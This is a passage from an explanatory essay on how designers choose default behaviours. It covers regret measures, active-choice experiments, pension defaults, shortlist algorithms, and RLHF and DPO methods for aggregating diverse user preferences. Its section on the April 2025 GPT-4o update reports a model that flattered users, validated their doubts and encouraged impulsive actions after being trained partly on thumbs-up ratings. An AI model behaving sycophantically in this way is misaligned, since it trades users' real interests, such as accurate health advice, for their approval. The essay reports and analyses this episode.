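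When the researchers only asked people to choose, almost everyone stayed with Google. Far more people chose Bing after being offered payment to try it, and the main difference between the two groups is two weeks of experience. So the first result doesn't show that Google users had no regret. Active choice reveals what people prefer given their beliefs about the options, and many Google users thought Bing was worse than they later found it to be. Similarly, making everyone in group 2 choose a style of answer wouldn't reveal that they would like C.

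The 40% in the last row overstates how many people preferred Bing. In a later survey of those who had kept it, 42% said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort, while 38% said they wanted to keep it. The figure is higher than 22% partly because more people accepted the two-day offer. Among those who accepted an offer, Bing's final share was 46% in the two-day group and about 35% in the group who chose after two weeks. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of users never pay attention to which search engine they use, and that the effort of changing it is negligible.

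Counting the people who switch can also exaggerate how much they had been losing. In the researchers' model, the median user of Google's Chrome browser would have to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks before trying it, and $2.99 after trying it. Many people were close to indifferent, so a small change in their opinion of Bing was enough to change their choice. Removing switching effort, inattention and mistaken beliefs would raise Bing's market share from 11% to 24%, but would gain each user only about $6 a year. If Bing became the default on every browser, users would lose an average of $73 a year, because many who strongly prefer Google would fail to switch back.

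The results come from people willing to install tracking software for money, and don't cover phones. Some people refused to try Bing even for $25, so we can't tell what they would have thought of it. They may have been the people who would have lost the most by switching.

### Showing people two answers

The side-by-side comparisons that developers use to train reward models avoid part of the problem, because a member of group 2 who has never heard of C may recognise that she likes it when she sees it. However, she can only choose between the answers she is shown.

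*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced the Community Alignment dataset of human preferences, argues that existing ways of collecting comparisons can't learn certain preferences. This can happen when the candidate answers are too similar. Suppose a designer gets both candidates from an assistant that gives a full explanation only 2% of the time and a short answer otherwise. Only about 4% of comparisons will then include one of each, or about 39 out of 1,000, of which group 2 makes about 12. Nearly all the others compare two short answers, so they show which short answer people prefer but not whether they want a full explanation. Generating four candidates instead of two hardly helps, since there is still only an 8% chance that any of them is a full explanation. If the designer deliberately generates one answer of each kind, every comparison gives evidence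 about which kind people prefer.

This conflicts somewhat with the earlier finding that developers should collect comparisons of answers their assistant would give. Such comparisons keep a reward model accurate for the assistant's current behaviour, but they can't show that users would be better off with different behaviour. A designer therefore needs some comparisons of each type.

A designer who learns about a preference doesn't have to satisfy it. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* treats representing varied preferences as an intermediate step, and doesn't recommend that assistants follow all of them. A quick comparison may also be a poor guide to what people want over time. Someone who enjoys one full explanation may be tired of full explanations after a week.

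### Ratings and the GPT-4o update

A designer can compare the average regret of two defaults, even if no user knows about both, by running an A/B test that randomly assigns users to one or the other. But the test needs a good measure of value, and users' immediate reactions can mislead, as an update to OpenAI's ChatGPT showed.

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of its GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version tried too hard to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Before the release, automated evaluations had generally looked good and the small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released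 it because of the positive signals from users, and later called that decision wrong.

Training may have caused part of the problem. The update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional signal of which answers were good. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting the model's tendency to flatter. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It published no figures, so we can't tell how much the ratings contributed.

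An answer can get a good rating even when the user's regret is large. Suppose the symptom assistant wrongly tells a worried user that a pain is nothing serious. She may be relieved and rate the answer highly, although a less welcome answer would have sent her to a doctor. Showing her both answers wouldn't necessarily help, because she might still choose the reassuring one. OpenAI lists side-by-side preferences, ratings and patterns of use among the measures it uses in A/B tests. A designer can detect this kind of regret only by following what happens to users afterwards or by having someone with medical knowledge judge the answers.

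### When preferences adapt

The methods so far assume that users already have a preference and the designer only needs to discover it. But people may stop wanting what they can't have. The philosopher Jon Elster discusses such adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour.

Measured regret can fall because users adapt, even if the default has not improved. Suppose group 2 spends a year with A and comes to value both A and C at 5. Its regret under A falls from 5 to zero, whether its members have learned to appreciate short answers or have given up hoping for better ones.

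To allow for adaptation, we can write user regret as

r_i(d | e) = max over a in M of u_i(a | e), minus u_i(d | e)

where *e* is the default under which the user formed their preferences. The designer can then check whether the same default comes out ahead under each set of preferences. If group 2 would value A at 1 and C at 8 after a year with C, then C is at least as good for it as A on both sets, and the designer doesn't have to decide which set is more authentic. But suppose that after a year with A, group 2 valued A at 6 and C at 5. Each set of preferences would then favour the default that produced it, and measuring regret more accurately wouldn't resolve the conflict.

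In *Utilitarianism* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed that the more desirable of two pleasures is the one preferred by all or almost all of the people who know both. For defaults, this suggests asking users who have tried both A and C. Their answers avoid the ignorance of alternatives that affects surveys, but these users may differ from everyone else. Some explored the settings page out of curiosity, and others were paid to try an alternative, like the people who tried Bing.

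Mill also wanted a verdict that would apply to everyone, and relied on the majority where experienced judges disagreed. If most people who have tried both options belong to group 1, they will say that A is better, which is true for them but not for group 2. A designer would have to apply the test separately to each kind of user, including kinds who rarely try anything new. The test has another weakness. Mill thought that some people who know both pleasures choose the lower one after losing their capacity for the higher. That may be true of some people, but it also gives a designer an excuse to ignore anyone whose answer the designer doesn't want.

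### Whether trying an option changes what people want

If people like an option more after a trial only because they have got used to it, the trial may have created the preference it was supposed to measure. Both learning and habit seem to have influenced people who tried Bing. Among those who chose to keep it after two weeks, 66% said it was better than they had expected and 57% said they had got used to it (they could give both reasons).

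Allcott and colleagues find that their predictions for market shares and benefits to users are almost the same under either explanation, because people value Bing more in both cases. If people instead come to like Google less while not using it, the predicted benefits of exposure are smaller.

The experiment offers some evidence for learning rather than habit. The researchers also offered Bing users $10 to use Google for two weeks. Afterwards, Google had 16% of their searches, compared with 18% among Bing users who had only made an active choice. If two weeks of use were enough to create a lasting preference, Google should have gained from the trial as Bing did. More likely, Bing users already knew what Google was like. But the groups had only 33 and 32 people, so this is weak evidence. Similarly, Larcom and colleagues argue that two days of disruption was too short to form new habits, and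 some commuters alternated between their old and new routes before settling on one.

A designer can test for habit by varying the order in which people try the options. Half the participants could use A for two weeks and then C, while the others use C and then A. Everyone then chooses. If 60% choose C in both groups, the order made no difference. If 80% choose C after using it last, but only 40% after using A last, many people are choosing whatever they have just been using. The designer would then need to wait longer before asking again, or accept that some users have no settled preference.

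### Choosing with bounds

Some users will never answer a survey or agree to a trial. Instead of guessing their preferences, a designer can work out the lowest and highest average loss that fits the evidence. Suppose a share P of users take part and have an average loss of m, and each of the others could lose anything from L to U. The average loss for everyone then lies between

P × m + (1 − P) × L and P × m + (1 − P) × U

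Such bounds can be wide. In the Illinois pension survey, 10% of members replied, and 28.2% of the defaulters who replied would choose another plan. If defaulters also replied at a rate of 10%, the share of all defaulters contacted who would choose another plan could be anywhere from about 3% to 93%, because we know nothing about the other 90%. The true figure is unlikely to be near either end, but researchers can narrow the range only by assuming something about the people who didn't reply.

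Manski notes that decision theorists have studied rules, such as maximin and minimax regret, for people who can't credibly assign probabilities to the possibilities. Suppose the designer of the symptom assistant is choosing between A, the current default, and C. Every user knows A and B but not C. The designer invites a random sample to try C, and 40% take part. Half of the participants are in group 1, a quarter in group 2 and a quarter in group 3. As before, a user who overrides the default loses 3 points, and anyone who gets C by default can go back to A.

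Without a trial, the participants would have contributed 0.7 points to the average loss under either default. The designer knows nothing about the 60% who declined, but assumes that none has a more extreme preference than groups 1 and 2. If they all resemble group 1, they lose nothing under A and 3 points each under C. If they all resemble group 2, they lose 5 points each under A and nothing under C.

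| Default | Average loss if those who declined resemble group 1 | If they resemble group 2 | Largest shortfall against the other default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: short direct answer | 0.7 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| C: full explanation | 2.5 | 0.7 | 1.8 |

Minimax regret, applied here to the designer, selects C. If C is not the default, users who would prefer it can't switch to it because they have never heard of it, whereas users who are given C and dislike it can return to an option they already know. C is the better default in this example, with an average loss of 1.7 compared with 1.9 for A.

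The advantage partly depends on users switching back. If nobody did, each member of group 1 would lose 4 points under C instead of 3. The largest shortfall would then be 2.6 for C and 2.8 for A, so the rule would still select C, even though A would be better by 0.3 points.

Stronger assumptions narrow the bounds but can change the choice. If the designer assumes that those who declined resemble those who took part, the two defaults tie. Manski would call this wishful extrapolation unless the designer had good evidence for it. A designer might instead reason that many people declined because they like A, and assume that at least half of those who declined resemble group 1. The largest shortfall for A then drops to 0.6 while C's stays at 1.8, so the rule selects A. This assumption is correct in the example, where exactly half of those who declined belong to group 1, but it leads to the slightly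 worse default. People may also decline because they wrongly expect to dislike C, as many Google users seem to have done with Bing, so a refusal is uncertain evidence of what they would think after trying it.

The bounds also cover only the options in the trial, so a designer who tested only A and C would not learn how much group 3 loses by not getting an answer in its first language.

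## Several defaults, random defaults, or asking first

A designer choosing between A and C may not need to give everyone the same option. Users could pick for themselves, or the designer could assign the two options at random or according to something known about each user. The table shows the regret each approach produces in the example, before counting any effort. The last row assumes that 80% of group 1 is under 45, 80% of group 2 is 45 or over, and group 3 is evenly divided.

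| Arrangement | Average regret | Largest regret | What it requires |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A for everyone | 1.9 | 5 | – |
| C for everyone | 2.2 | 4 | – |
| Each user picks A or C | 0.2 | 1 | Effort and good judgement from every user |
| A for four-ninths of users at random, C for the rest | 2.1 | 2.2 expected, 5 after the draw | Treating similar users differently |
| A for under-45s, C for the rest | 1.0 | 5 | Knowing users' ages |

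### Letting users pick from a shortlist

If everyone picks well from a shortlist of A and C, only group 3 has any regret. Its members pick C and lose 1 point because B is missing. The other pairs are worse, with a largest regret of 3 for A and B, and 4 for B and C.

Picking takes effort, though, so the shortlist has a lower average loss than A only if choosing adds less than 1.7 points to each user's loss, or less than 1.1 if informed users could override A by adding 3 points to their own. Users also have to recognise what suits them. If they all picked at random, average regret would be 2.05, slightly worse than giving everyone A.

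With three options, a designer can check every pair, but a hotel site or car dealer may have thousands of items. Nanongkai, Das Sarma and colleagues (2010), in *Regret-Minimizing Representative Databases*, propose the k-regret query, which picks *k* items so that no user's regret ratio is large. It minimises

max over f in F of [max over p in D of f(p) − max over p in S of f(p)] / [max over p in D of f(p)]

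where D is the whole database, S is the shortlist, f(p) is the value of item *p* to a user, and F is the set of all users who might turn up. They assume that each user gives every attribute a weight of zero or more and adds up the results, but they don't need to know anyone's weights.

In their example, car buyers care about fuel economy and power. A Toyota Prius gets 51 miles per gallon and has 134 horsepower, a Ford Fusion 41 and 191, and a Nissan Altima Hybrid 35 and 198. Each of the two other cars is worse than one of these on both counts. If the dealer can show only two cars, the best pair is the Prius and the Fusion. The worst-served buyer is then one who cares only about power and gets 191 horsepower instead of 198, a regret ratio of 3.5%.

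Nanongkai and colleagues' greedy algorithm starts with the item that is best on the first attribute. It then repeatedly finds the user with the highest regret ratio and adds that user's favourite item. Here it starts with the Prius. The worst-served buyer again cares only about power, so the algorithm adds the Altima. The largest regret ratio for that pair is 4.8%, slightly higher than for the best pair.

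The greedy algorithm has no proven guarantee, but another of their algorithms does. It sorts items into boxes according to all their attributes except the last, and keeps the item in each box that is best on the last attribute. It also keeps the best item in the database on each of the other attributes. The largest regret ratio is then at most

(d − 1) / (t + d − 1)

where *d* is the number of attributes and *t* is (k − d + 1)^(1/(d − 1)), rounded down. With two attributes this equals 1/k, so ten items are enough to keep everyone's regret ratio to 10% or less, however large the database. With six attributes and 20 items, it guarantees only 83%.

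The greedy algorithm did much better than that in tests on artificial data. With 20 items and six attributes, its largest ratio was at most 16%. On three of four real databases, the best algorithm got the ratio below 1% with ten items. On the fourth, which had nine attributes, the greedy algorithm's ratio was almost 17%.

Like minimax regret, the k-regret query isn't affected by new items that are nobody's favourite, so a manufacturer can't steer the choice by adding cars that no buyer wants.

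Zeighami and Wong (2016), in *Minimizing Average Regret Ratio in Database*, instead pick the shortlist with the lowest average regret ratio. They report in a later paper that both versions are NP-hard, so large cases may take too long to solve exactly, but they give an exact method for the average version when items have only two attributes.

For larger problems, they use the fact that the average regret ratio is supermodular, meaning that adding an item reduces it less when the shortlist is longer. Average regret in points has the same property. In the symptom assistant, adding A to a shortlist of just B lowers average regret by 3.0 points, but adding it to B and C lowers it by only 2.0. Their greedy algorithm starts with the whole database and repeatedly removes the item whose removal raises the average regret ratio least. In the example, it removes B first, leaving A and C, the best pair.

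The algorithm's average ratio is at most (exp(t) − 1)/t times the lowest possible, where t = s/(1 − s) and *s* measures how much less an item can contribute when all the others are present than when it is alone. This factor is 1.7 at s = 0.5 but about 900 at s = 0.9, so the guarantee may be too loose to be useful for a real database. On three real databases, the algorithm had the lowest average ratio of the four methods tested. The researchers simulated users for two of these by drawing weights at random, and estimated preferences for the third from people's music ratings.

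A designer who uses the average needs to know how preferences are distributed, but a sample of users is enough to estimate this. By Zeighami and Wong's formula, the average ratio among about 10,000 randomly chosen users is within 0.03 of the true average with 95% confidence, however large the population.

### Assigning defaults at random

If the designer gives each user a four-ninths chance of A and a five-ninths chance of C, group 1's expected regret is 4 × 5/9 and group 2's is 5 × 4/9, both about 2.2, while group 3's is 1.4. This mix minimizes the largest expected regret for any group. The average regret is about 2.1, between the averages for A and C. Mixing defaults can't produce a lower average than the best single default, so it only appeals to a designer worried about large losses.

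Whether random assignment reduces large losses depends on whether we measure them before or after the draw. Among 1,000 users, giving everyone C makes 500 people lose 4 points. Random assignment reduces that number to about 278, but about 133 members of group 2 draw A and lose 5. Minimax regret still selects C if we judge losses after the draw.

A designer could defend the draw by saying that everyone had the same chance of each option. For group 1, that is better than being certain to get C. But with so many users, the designer knows that about 133 people will lose 5 points each, though not which people. A group 1 user who draws C still loses 4 points on every answer, so having had a chance of A may be little comfort to her.

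The difference also matters under less extreme rules. If we square each user's actual regret after the draw, the average is 8.2, about the same as for C alone, but it falls to 4.4 if we square each user's expected regret. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) prove in *When to Ask a Question* that an assistant judged on the outcomes users actually get never needs to randomise, because a random answer can do no better on average than the best of the answers it might produce.

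An assistant could avoid much of this dispute by drawing the default again for every question. Over many questions, each group 1 user's average regret would approach 2.2, but the assistant's style would keep changing for no apparent reason. A pension plan that nobody can leave allows only one draw, so the losses after the draw seem more important there.

### Spreading the risk of a mistake

Manski recommends dividing people between options for a different reason, which is that the designer may not know which is better. In *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, Manski (2009) imagines a disease that kills everyone who isn't treated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If everyone gets the same treatment, either all survive or all die. If half get each, half are certain to survive. Manski thinks one can reasonably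 argue for either policy.

Minimax regret, applied to the designer, always favours dividing people when there are two options and either could be better. Suppose that the new option could raise the average value by at most G points or lower it by at most H. If a share δ of people get it, the designer could fall short by (1 − δ)G or by δH. The larger of these is as small as possible when they are equal, which gives

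δ = G / (G + H)

In the earlier trial, where 60% of those invited declined to try C, C could be better than A by up to 3.0 points or worse by up to 1.8. To minimise the largest possible shortfall, the designer should give C to 62.5% of users, which reduces it from 1.8 to about 1.1. A designer who could assign probabilities and wanted the highest expected average would normally choose a single option. Manski (2023) notes in *Social Planning under Uncertainty* that with more than two options, minimax regret doesn't always recommend a mix.

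Dividing people between policies also helps show which policy works better. Manski suggests recalculating the shares for each new group as results come in. In his invented example, pupils complete an average of 2.7 of the four years of high school, and nobody knows what effect a new summer programme would have. Under the formula, 32.5% of the first year's pupils get the programme. As their results arrive, the share for later years rises to 40%, 50%, 70% and finally 100%, when it is clear that the programme raises the average to 3.1. No group has to accept a worse policy for the sake of later groups, because each division is the minimax-regret choice given what is known at the time.

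Manski takes seriously the objection that similar people should get the same treatment. Democracies usually insist on this, for instance by taxing people with identical incomes and deductions equally. But they also pick people at random for tax audits and jury service. Manski shows how a planner can account for the objection by subtracting a fixed amount from welfare whenever similar people are treated differently. The best policy may then be to give them all the same option.

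This case for random assignment is convincing while the designer doesn't know which default is better on average, but it doesn't deal with disagreement between users. Once the evidence showed that A had the higher average value, Manski's rule would give A to everyone, and group 2 would still lose 5 points. But the same evidence might show which users prefer C, and the designer could then give them a different default.

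### Different defaults for different groups

Goda and Manchester (2013) studied a default based on age in *Incorporating Employee Heterogeneity into Default Rules for Retirement Plan Selection*. In 2002 a large non-profit employer let 925 union employees switch from a traditional pension, which pays by a formula based on earnings, to an individual investment account. Employees who didn't choose within six months were moved to the account if they were under 45, and otherwise kept the pension.

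NBER's *Default Rules for Retirement Plan Selection* (2010) reports that having the account as the default made employees 60 percentage points more likely to end up with it. Just under half of employees made an active choice, and 70% of those picked the plan they would have got by default. This suggests the age rule suited most of them, although some may have taken the default as advice. The remaining 30% picked the other plan, and some employees who never chose may have been equally badly matched.

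Goda and Manchester also looked for the cutoff age that would give employees the most pension wealth in total, after allowing for risk. The best cutoff is lower if employees dislike risk more, because the traditional pension then suits more of them. It also depends on how the account invests their money. Treating a 44-year-old and a 45-year-old differently does little harm if the best cutoff falls between them, because the two plans should be about equally good for the average employee at that age. Moving a 30-year-old to the account would be a more serious error if she intends to stay for her whole career and would have done better with the traditional pension.

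In the symptom assistant, the age rule lowers average regret from 1.9 to 1.0, even though it gives a fifth of groups 1 and 2 the wrong option. But the 6% of users who are in group 2 and under 45 lose 5 points each, so under minimax regret the default would still be C for everyone. And if age correctly identified fewer than about 54% of the members of groups 1 and 2, giving everyone A would have the lowest average regret.

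Manski says that treating people differently because of their characteristics is often uncontroversial when there is reason to think they will respond differently. The objection is that a default based on age is a stereotype, and the people who don't fit it lose out. A random draw at least spreads the losses by chance, whereas someone with unusual tastes for her age will lose out with every product that uses the same age-based rule. She may also feel that the designer has judged her without knowing her.

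Tailoring defaults to users also reduces their privacy. An employer already knows its employees' ages, but an assistant would have to ask or guess. Park and colleagues point out that preferences can be related to race, gender or income. A user may not want to reveal her exact finances just to get better holiday suggestions. A designer could use less sensitive information, such as a phone's language setting, and let users see and correct what the assistant has assumed.

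### Asking before answering

An assistant can avoid guessing from someone's age by asking what they want, but each question is a burden. Park and colleagues model this trade-off for a single request, such as planning a holiday. The user has *n* yes-or-no preferences that the request doesn't mention. Users come in two types, one inclined to say yes to everything and the other to say no, but each preference has a probability *p* of being the opposite of what is usual for the type. The assistant asks about *k* preferences and guesses the rest. The user's utility is

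n − k − B

where B is the number of wrong guesses, so a question is as bad for the user as a wrong guess.

Suppose there are ten preferences, *p* is 0.1 and the two types are equally common. If the assistant asks nothing, it gets five preferences wrong on average, for a utility of 5. If it asks one question and assumes that the other nine preferences match the answer, it gets 1.62 wrong on average, and utility rises to 7.38. A second question would lower utility to 6.56, because it subtracts a point and doesn't make the remaining guesses more accurate.

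Now suppose that 90% of users belong to one type.

| Average utility | Majority type | Minority type | All users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No questions | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |
| One question, with guesses that match the answer | 7.38 | 7.38 | 7.38 |

Never asking is best on average, but it leaves the minority with almost nothing. Park and colleagues' main warning is that an assistant that maximises average utility may decide that asking isn't worth the trouble, and so keep giving unusual users what the majority wants.

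To see how concern for equality affects the results, they use a welfare measure that gives more weight to users with low utility. As that weight increases, the best number of questions can rise at first, but eventually falls. At the most extreme weight, only the worst-off possible user counts. However many questions the assistant asks, that user could disagree with every remaining guess and end up with zero utility, so asking doesn't help. This result depends on a question reducing utility as much as a wrong guess does. If questions reduce it less, asking about everything guarantees each user a positive utility.

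Park and colleagues tested the idea on 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi, counting each person's top two as liked and the rest as not liked. They subtracted 0.3 points for each question and 1 point for each wrong guess. Asking four questions gave the highest average utility, and the best number rose to nine and then ten as they gave more weight to inequality.

The test is weaker evidence than it appears for asking more questions. Under the stated rules, asking about all ten kinds gives everyone a utility of 7. But everyone likes exactly two kinds, so an assistant that asked nothing and guessed that the user liked none would make two mistakes, giving everyone a utility of 8 with no inequality. The results also come from simulated questions, and the researchers chose the penalty of 0.3 per question instead of measuring how much people mind being asked.

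The model also assumes that the assistant knows how common each type of user is, that everyone finds questions equally burdensome, and that nothing carries over to the next request. If an assistant can remember the user's choice, asking becomes more attractive. Suppose the burden of asking a user of the symptom assistant to choose between A and C is 3 points. Letting users choose is better than giving everyone A by an average of 1.7 points per answer, so asking is worthwhile for anyone who will use the assistant at least twice.

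## How the default behaviour of AI assistants is chosen

An assistant uses its default behaviour when it answers without asking what the user wants. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) treats a language model's default as its response to a neutrally worded prompt that specifies no point of view and follows no earlier conversation. Developers can adjust the default with written instructions, but much of it comes from training on people's comparisons of answers. That training has to combine the preferences of people who disagree, often by a rule that nobody deliberately chose.

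### From many raters to one policy

A model first learns to imitate text, including examples of good answers. Developers then fit a reward model to raters' comparisons of answers and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the trained model a policy because it assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt.

Developers influence the default behaviour as soon as they recruit raters, since a group that supplies half the comparisons gets half the weight. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems then keep only the majority verdict on each pair of answers and treat disagreement as noise. A reward model fitted to these verdicts ranks answers by how many rivals they beat in a majority vote, which is the Copeland rule. If developers instead keep the percentage of raters who preferred each answer in a pair, the ranking follows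 the Borda count.

This can change the default. Suppose group 1 grows from 50% to 51% of the symptom assistant's users and the other groups shrink in proportion. A then beats both other options by 51% to 49%, so it comes first under the Copeland rule, but C still has the highest Borda count.

Reinforcement learning then magnifies small differences in score. Under ideal conditions, the probability of each answer after training is proportional to

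(probability before training) × exp(t × score)

where t is the strength of training. A higher t means a weaker penalty for moving away from the model's earlier behaviour. The table uses the scores that the reward model gave in the example (0 for A, −0.42 for B and 0.42 for C), and assumes that the model started by giving each style equally often.

| How often the assistant gives each style | A | B | C |
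| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| t = 1 | 31% | 21% | 48% |
| t = 5 | 11% | 1% | 88% |
| t = 10 | 1.5% | under 0.1% | 98.5% |

Half of users prefer A to C, yet strong training makes the model give C almost every time. The default also depends on how often the model gave each answer before anyone compared them. If it had originally given A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each, it would still give A 68% of the time at t = 5.

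Some developers skip the reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with unlimited data, DPO still gives the largest increase in probability to the answers with the highest Borda counts. Other methods rescale rewards during training, but *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) argues that one common form of rescaling works poorly when different users' rewards follow different distributions.

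### The case for average reward

Shirali and colleagues also ask what a single policy should aim for when users fall into several types. They consider rules that score an answer using only each type's reward for that answer. Because many sets of rewards can fit the same comparisons, they require a rule to rank answers the same way whichever set is used. They prove that, under weak technical conditions, only a weighted sum of the rewards (plus a constant) meets this requirement. They recommend giving each user equal weight, because unequal weights would need a strong justification.

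The result excludes maximin because comparisons show how much more a person values one answer than another, but not how well off either answer leaves them. Adding 10 to all of group 3's values would switch the maximin choice from B to C without changing any of the group's comparisons. The proof shows only that comparisons lack information that maximin needs, not that averaging is fairer. A developer with other evidence of how badly off group 3 is could still use maximin.

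Minimax regret isn't excluded, because it also uses the user's rewards for other answers, and adding a constant to all of a user's rewards leaves their regret unchanged. But a user's regret still depends on which answers are available.

Even a developer who accepts the average can't learn it from anonymous comparisons alone. Shirali and colleagues find that two comparisons from each rater let a developer partly correct DPO. As the earlier example of two populations showed, a second comparison can reveal differences that stay hidden when each person answers only one.

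Halpern and colleagues report the stronger result that, under certain assumptions, two comparisons per person reveal the whole distribution of user types. The developer could then apply any rule for combining preferences. The time people take to answer may also show how strongly they feel.

If one rater of every type judges each pair, DPO can be modified to learn the best policy exactly, but only from the cases in which all the raters agree. Under the Bradley–Terry model, each rater's odds of choosing A over C are exp(difference in reward), so the odds of everyone choosing A rather than everyone choosing C are exp(sum of the differences). We can therefore estimate the sum from the unanimous verdicts and divide it by the number of raters to get the average.

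Unanimous verdicts can be rare. Under the earlier model of people's mistakes, if one member of each of the symptom assistant's three groups compares A and C, all three agree about 21% of the time when they make many mistakes and only 1.5% of the time when they make few. Shirali and colleagues prove that no direct method of this kind can use the remaining data and still guarantee finding the best policy. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, which takes more computing and storage.

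They also object that DPO promotes mediocrity. In their example, three equally common types of user want summaries of different lengths.

| Value of the summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Short and long summaries each have an average value of 1.33, and medium ones have an average of 1. But medium summaries win 50.3% of comparisons, slightly more than the others, so DPO favours them. Shirali and colleagues count this as a failure because they judge by the average. A developer who minimised the largest regret or maximised the lowest value would also pick the medium summary, since its largest regret is 3 instead of 4 and its lowest value is 1 instead of 0. Whether the medium summary is mediocre or a good compromise therefore depends on which rule the developer chooses.

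### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, were early proponents of training a language model for its worst-off users. Their method has two stages. The first sorts raters into groups without being told who belongs together. It fits several reward models, assigns raters to the models that best explain their choices, refits the models, and repeats. The second stage looks for the policy π that achieves

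max over π of [min over u of R_u(π) − K(π)/t]

where R_u(π) is the average reward of group u, and K(π) measures how far the policy has moved from the model's earlier behaviour.

Their argument starts from a quantity they call the alignment gap. This is how well a group would do under a policy trained only for it, minus how well it does under the shared policy. Apart from the penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour, it is the group's user regret. They prove that training on a single reward model leaves a gap of at least a constant times

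ε × (1 − η)

where ε measures how distinctive the group's preferences are and η is its share of the population. Small groups with unusual tastes therefore have the largest guaranteed loss. In one of their experiments, most raters wanted film reviews with positive sentiment and a minority wanted concise ones. Standard training produced very positive reviews and ignored length.

Chakraborty and colleagues describe the problem in terms of regret, but they maximise the lowest reward instead of minimising the largest regret. With the example's original values, their method selects B because group 3 is the worst off. However, a reward model learned from comparisons has no natural zero. If the developer shifts each group's scores so that they average zero, the lowest score is −2.33 for A, −2.67 for B and −0.67 for C, and the method selects C. If the developer instead gives each group's best answer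 a score of zero, every other score is minus the group's regret, and the method becomes minimax regret. The choice of zero point can therefore determine which rule the developer is using.

A later paper, *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025), reports that the method serves a minority worse as the minority's share of the data shrinks, plausibly because the minority's reward model has less data to learn from. This is a serious limitation for a method meant to protect minorities. The paper proposes letting the groups' reward models share what they have in common.

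The survey *RLHF* (2025) describes a version of DPO that keeps increasing the weight of whichever demographic group has the highest training loss. It reports that the method narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups by 34% on one benchmark, without lowering the average win rate. But like other worst-group training, the method can concentrate on a group whose choices are hard to predict whatever the model does.

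Other researchers treat the rule as the developer's choice. *Projection Optimization* (2025) presents maximin as the extreme case of a family of rules and lets each group combine its objectives in its own way. It also aims to minimise the squared distance between what each group gets and a target for that group, which resembles squaring regret before averaging. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) compares the average, the product and the lowest of the groups' rewards. As data accumulates, all three can be learned at the same rate, so a developer has no statistical reason to prefer one. However, comparisons alone cannot determine where a group's zero point should be.

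### Minimising the largest regret

No published method appears to train a language model to minimise the largest regret of any user group, but several related methods contain parts of this approach. Konti and colleagues, among others, use minimax regret to train predictive models. *PAGAR* (2023) calculates a policy's regret under each of several possible reward functions, but these are guesses about what one demonstrator wants, so they represent the designer's uncertainty. *Leave No One Undermined* (2025) studies a planner who dislikes unequal regret between subgroups, for decisions such as who should receive a treatment.

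The closest relative already used with language models is Tchebycheff scalarisation, which *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) lists among the ways developers combine several rewards. It minimises the largest weighted shortfall from an ideal score. *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a smoothed version, which minimises

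μ log Σ exp(w_i (z_i − r_i) / μ)

where r_i is the score on objective *i*, z_i is the ideal score, w_i is a weight and μ controls the smoothing. When μ is close to zero, only the largest weighted shortfall counts. When μ is very large, the method behaves like a weighted sum. The objectives are normally qualities such as helpfulness or brevity. If a developer used groups of users instead, and set each ideal to the group's best achievable reward, the formula would range from minimax regret to average regret.

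That best achievable reward is hard to find. Training a separate policy for every group would be expensive. In theory, a developer can avoid this by sampling answers from the model before reinforcement learning and estimating how much each group would gain if the good ones became more common. But a sample may miss answers that the model rarely gives. If the symptom assistant almost never replied in group 3's first language, the estimate would leave out the answer that suits the group best. Group 3's regret would then look small, and training would give the group little weight.

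### Losing the ability to follow other views

Whichever rule sets the default, users lose less if the assistant changes its behaviour on request. Dierking and colleagues tested whether training a model towards one point of view makes this harder. They used CDEval, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers at opposite ends of one of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism versus collectivism.

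The researchers trained one copy of a model towards each end of each dimension, making 12 copies. They did this with three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4), using supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce the chosen answers. They also tested DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and reinforcement learning on Llama-3.1. During training, they measured three things on questions the models had not seen:

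- which answer the model gave by default;
- whether it could follow either point of view when told to;
- whether it could recognise which answer expressed which view.

With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the favoured side on nearly all the new questions before finishing one pass through the training data. As training continued, they also became worse at following the opposite view, even on topics that training had left out. In the reinforcement learning and DPO runs, weakening the penalty for moving away from earlier behaviour had the same effect. By the end of fine-tuning, Llama-3.1's scores for both following and recognising views were close to zero. A question counts only if the model succeeds for both sides, so a model that ignores instructions and always gives its trained answer scores zero.

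When a model failed to follow the opposite view, it was mostly because it couldn't. It usually couldn't recognise the matching answer either, and only a small share of failures looked like refusals. Dierking and colleagues then trained the Llama-3.1 copies to recognise both sides. After a few updates, both scores rose above 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained defaults. The recognition questions were worded much like the instructions to adopt a view, so some of the recovery may reflect practice with similar prompts. Still, the results suggest that a developer can give an assistant a firm default without making it unable to do anything else.

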